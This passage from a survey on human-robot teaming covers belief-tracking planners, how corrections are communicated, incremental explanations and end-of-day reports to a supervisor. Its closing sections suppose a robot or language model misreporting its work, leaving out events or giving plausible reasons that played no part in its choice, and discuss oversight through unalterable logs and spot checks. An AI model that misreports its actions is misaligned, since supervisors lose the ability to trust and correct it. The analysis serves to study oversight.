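The older planner, HATP/EHDA, scored low mostly because of the problems Favier and colleagues chose. In seven out of eight problems, the person started with at least one false belief, which HATP/EHDA can handle only if a designer writes special rules for it. It solved every problem in which the person and the robot started with the same beliefs, and 7.1% of the others. The results are therefore more informative about false beliefs people have at the start of a task than about those they form because they left the room.

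The earlier 2022 version also found a plan for every problem in two settings, while HATP/EHDA found one for 21.8%. About 80% of HATP/EHDA's failures involved an action that turned out to be impossible, such as fetching pasta from a room it was no longer in. The rest were deadlocks, such as the person waiting for the robot to add salt that was already in the water.

A success rate of 100% means that the plan works if the person's beliefs change as the planner assumes. No people took part, so the tests don't show how often they do. The more informative result is that the robot could sometimes stay silent despite a false belief. More than 87.5% of the problems in 2023 involved a false belief at some point, but only 72.6% of the plans included a message. Letting the robot delay its actions reduced the share of plans with messages by only 4.5 percentage points, partly because Favier and colleagues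 kept a delay only if it did not make the person wait. They also assumed that messages take no time and all require the same effort, so the tests don't show how much effort the avoided messages would have taken.

The planner's model of a person's beliefs can be wrong when the person sees that something is missing. If they think the pasta is in the kitchen, walk in and find none, the planner still records that they believe it is there. Seeing the pasta elsewhere would correct the recorded belief, but seeing an empty shelf does not, because the planner has no separate fact for "the pasta is not here". The robot may then tell people what they can already see. According to a project summary from the Université de Toulouse, the team later revised how the planner manages beliefs to address this.

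### Several possible worlds

People who leave a robot working expect some things to have changed when they return. The colleague back from lunch assumes that the robot has done something but may not know what. The planners described so far can't represent this uncertainty because they model a person as either knowing a fact or being wrong about it.

Shekhar and colleagues instead use an epistemic planner, which plans with what agents know and don't know as well as with physical facts. The planner keeps a set of possible worlds for the person. Each world is a complete description of how things might be, given what the person thinks the robot could have done.

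In their example, a person and a robot have to sort cubes into two boxes, with cubes from different tables in different boxes. A red cube is on the main table, where the robot works, and a white one is on another table. The person walks over to fetch the white cube, and the robot picks up the red one. The person is looking the other way, so they consider two worlds possible, one where the robot has picked up the red cube and one where it has done nothing. By the time they have the white cube, there are four possible worlds, because the red cube could be on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2. The robot has actually put it in box 1.

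When the person returns, they can see that the cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, which rules out two worlds. If the boxes are transparent, the person can also see which box the cube is in. If the boxes are opaque, the person doesn't know where to put the white cube. The robot can tell them that box 2 is empty, or wait for them to ask.

With a third cube, the robot can also show the person where the red cube is. Suppose a yellow cube also started on the main table, and the robot is still holding it when the person returns. If the robot puts it in box 1 while they watch, they can work out that the red cube is in there too. Placing the yellow cube is already part of the task, so the robot conveys this without any extra action. But it has to hold that cube back until the person returns, which is worthwhile only if the task can wait.

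Keeping track of so many worlds takes a lot of computing. If the robot has m choices at each step and can take up to K actions while the person is away, the number of combinations grows roughly as mᴷ. With three choices, two actions give 9 combinations and four give 81. The planner must also consider each thing the person might do, which multiplies the total further.

| Problem | Robot's actions while person is away (K) | Most worlds considered | Planning time |
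|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cubes, transparent boxes | 2 | 4 | 9 seconds |
| 2 cubes, opaque boxes | 2 | 4 | 14 seconds |
| 3 cubes, opaque boxes | 2 | 7 | 16 minutes |
| 3 cubes, opaque boxes | 4 | 14 | 3.5 hours |
| Cooking dinner | 4 | 5 | 9 minutes |

The robot needs 3.5 hours to prepare for four unseen actions, so it can't plan this way for an afternoon of deliveries. Shekhar and colleagues accept this limit and aim the method at short, intricate face-to-face tasks. They assume the person knows which actions the robot can take and what it has left to do. They were still evaluating the planner with people when they published. At *HAXP* (2026), an ICAPS workshop on human-aware and explainable planning, Gabriele Sartor and Alami presented a successor that integrates agents' expectations.

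People's expectations matter because they rarely find all possible worlds equally believable. The office supervisor might admit that the robot could have used a shared tray, but still assume that it made two trips. Bolander and Grosinger's logic can represent this because it ranks each person's possible worlds by plausibility. It also distinguishes what someone expects from what they will know once they have looked. Before Hanna tastes what is in the dispenser, she expects sugar, and the robot can predict that she expects this and that tasting will end the expectation. Bolander and Grosinger prove that a program can find a relevant announcement, if there is one, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

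The ranking also shows that a robot can reasonably wait for questions when a person is uncertain, but not when the person is confidently mistaken. Someone who can't tell which box holds the red cube knows to ask, while the supervisor is sure about the two trips and so sees no reason to ask.

### Misconceptions about plans

A person may also be wrong about whether a plan will work. Maayan Shvo, Toryn Klassen and Sheila McIlraith addressed this in 2022. As Favier and colleagues describe it, their agent reasons about what others believe, including what they believe about each other, and looks for mistaken beliefs about whether their plans will work. It can then correct a mistaken belief by telling the person, or change the world so that the belief becomes true. Suppose a colleague plans to unlock a cupboard with a key from the top drawer, but the delivery robot has moved the key. The robot can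 tell the colleague where the key is, or put it back before they get there so that they don't have to do anything differently.

Favier and colleagues point out that this approach takes the agents' plans and beliefs as given and assumes the agents can be controlled. The LAAS-CNRS planners predict the person's choices instead of assuming control, but they still need a model of the person's task.

The robot can be the one that lacks information. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents’ Beliefs* (2023) describes a person who has chosen either coffee or juice, but the robot doesn't know which. The robot can ask, or wait and see which one the person picks up. If the person picks up the juice without realising that the robot can't reach a glass, the robot has to explain that the task has failed.

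All of these methods depend on knowing where the person's beliefs are wrong. Tracking when the person is present lets the robot predict a mistaken belief before it causes trouble, but misses mistakes that don't come from absence, such as when someone in the room misunderstands what they see. The system by Hiranaka and colleagues described in the previous section infers mistaken beliefs from the person's behaviour, so it can find those too. However, it has to wait until the person does something revealing, which may be too late if the first sign is that they salt the food a second time. A robot could base its first estimate on presence and revise that estimate when the person's actions don't fit it.

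In the planners above, a message always changes the person's belief immediately, but a real person may not accept a correction. *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to this, and warns that even an accurate correction can fail if people find it intrusive or unreliable.

### Explaining one step at a time

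A long correction is hard to take in all at once. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, have the robot split an explanation into parts and give each part just before the step that needs it. They start from model reconciliation, so each part consists of corrections to the human's model. Their method outputs a list of pairs ⟨eₖ, tₖ⟩, where eₖ is the set of corrections the robot gives before step tₖ.

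They developed three versions. In the strictest, the plan the person expects has to match the robot's plan from the beginning up to the current point, even after later corrections. This is hard because a new fact can make an old step look wrong. If the delivery robot goes to the kitchen first and only later mentions that reception closes at noon, the supervisor may wonder why it did not start at reception. In a looser version, the robot explains only its next action, on the assumption that busy people don't reconsider earlier steps.

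The remaining version allows for several equally good plans. The robot does not explain itself as long as at least one of the best plans in the human's model begins with the same steps as its own. To check this without listing all the best plans, the planner computes the lowest plan cost in the human's model twice, once with no restriction and once requiring the plan to begin with the robot's opening steps. If the two costs are equal, the robot does not need to explain anything yet.

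Zakershahrak and colleagues recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated rover on Mars. The instructions left out several facts, including that the rover had limited storage and had to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable while also solving spatial puzzles. The researchers had made two of the actions random, and they discarded the responses of 56 people who failed to identify these, which left 18 to 20 people in each group.

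| When the rover explained | Actions questioned (2 were wrong) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 7.3 | 80% |
| In parts, at random times | 8.8 | 75% |
| In parts, matching the whole plan so far | 5.3 | 86% |
| In parts, matching the next action | 5.3 | 85% |
| In parts, matching any best plan | 4.9 | 87% |

People were more accurate with the three timed methods (p < 0.001) and reported less workload overall (p = 0.0068). They did worse when the parts of the explanation came at random times than when they heard everything at the start, so breaking up the explanation was not enough by itself. No timed method was significantly better than another.

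Zakershahrak and colleagues take the drop in questioned actions as a sign of greater trust. Much of the drop was clearly an improvement, because most of the questioned actions were fine. But explanations can also lead people to drop justified doubts. If accuracy is the share of the 30 actions that people judged correctly, the averages imply that people who heard everything at the start missed about 0.3 of the two wrong actions on average, while those who received timed explanations missed 0.45 to 0.55. The groups were small, so this difference may be due to chance. However, a supervisor's main job is to catch wrong actions, and the study had only two.

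Participants saw every action, so these explanations suited people who were busy rather than away. For someone who returns halfway through, the same principle suggests organising a report around what they have to do next. The robot could mention the locker when the colleague gets up to fetch the parcel, without ever explaining the detour it made an hour earlier.

### What to put in a report

Suppose the supervisor comes back at five, after ten deliveries of 12 steps each. A complete log has 120 entries, and few people will read it. The robot could narrate the log in sentences, which would make each entry easier to understand, but there would still be 120 of them, so a useful report has to leave some entries out.

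Under the relevance test, the robot reports what would change the supervisor's next action. It could instead report the steps the supervisor would not have expected, which an explicable planner already scores. It could also pick the moments when its choice mattered most, by comparing the value of its best and worst options at each step. All three methods depend on a model that may be wrong. If the robot's model leaves out spills, putting the parcel next to open coffee appears unimportant, and a summary of important moments would skip it.

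The designer should therefore require the report to include some events regardless of what the robot would select. Once the supervisor has said that parcels must stay away from open drinks, the report should list every time the two were on one tray, even if the robot's model predicts no harm. A random sample is a poor substitute, because a report that described three of the ten deliveries in detail would include the one with the shared tray only 30% of the time.

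Language models make narration easy because they can turn a log into fluent prose and answer follow-up questions, but fluency is not evidence of accuracy. A model could leave out the shared tray, or give a sensible reason for it that had no effect on the planner's choice. At the 2026 ICAPS workshop, researchers presented papers on whether language models explain plans well and on how hard it is to lie in model reconciliation.

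### Reports compared with legible actions

Unlike a legible movement, a report can inform someone who was away. It may also take less effort. If making the route legible adds 2 units of effort to each of ten deliveries, the robot uses 20 extra units, possibly with nobody watching, while a supervisor might need 3 units to read one report. But a report at the end of the day comes too late for a teammate working alongside the robot.

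Reports also provide a different kind of evidence. A supervisor who watched the robot make two trips knows that it did. One who reads about two trips has only the robot's account. Suppose they were already confident, with probability p, that the robot made two trips. The robot always reports two trips correctly, but with probability f it also reports a shared tray as two trips. After reading a report of two trips, the supervisor should believe it with probability

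p / (p + (1 − p) · f).

With p = 0.8, a report from an honest and accurate robot (f = 0) raises this probability to 1. If the robot misreports half of its shared trays, the probability rises only to 0.89. If it misreports all of them, the probability stays at 0.80, so the report provides no information.

The calculation is the same for a report that lists only exceptions, with f as the chance that the robot leaves a shared tray off it. The supervisor then learns from what the report doesn't mention, which is convincing only if omissions are rare. The robot can omit something without being dishonest, because it may have no sensor that could detect a damp corner, or no fact in its model to record one.

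The supervisor can check some of the account independently. A log that the robot cannot alter protects against later changes, but it may still omit events. Spot checks can reveal some of these. If the robot has reported three damp parcels as dry and the supervisor opens a random fifth of all parcels, the chance of finding at least one of the three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

Even a perfect report may come too late to prevent damage, as with the log in the supervision game. When a step can't be undone and the robot doesn't know whether the supervisor would object, it should wait to take that step until the supervisor is back, as the cooking robot did with the salt.
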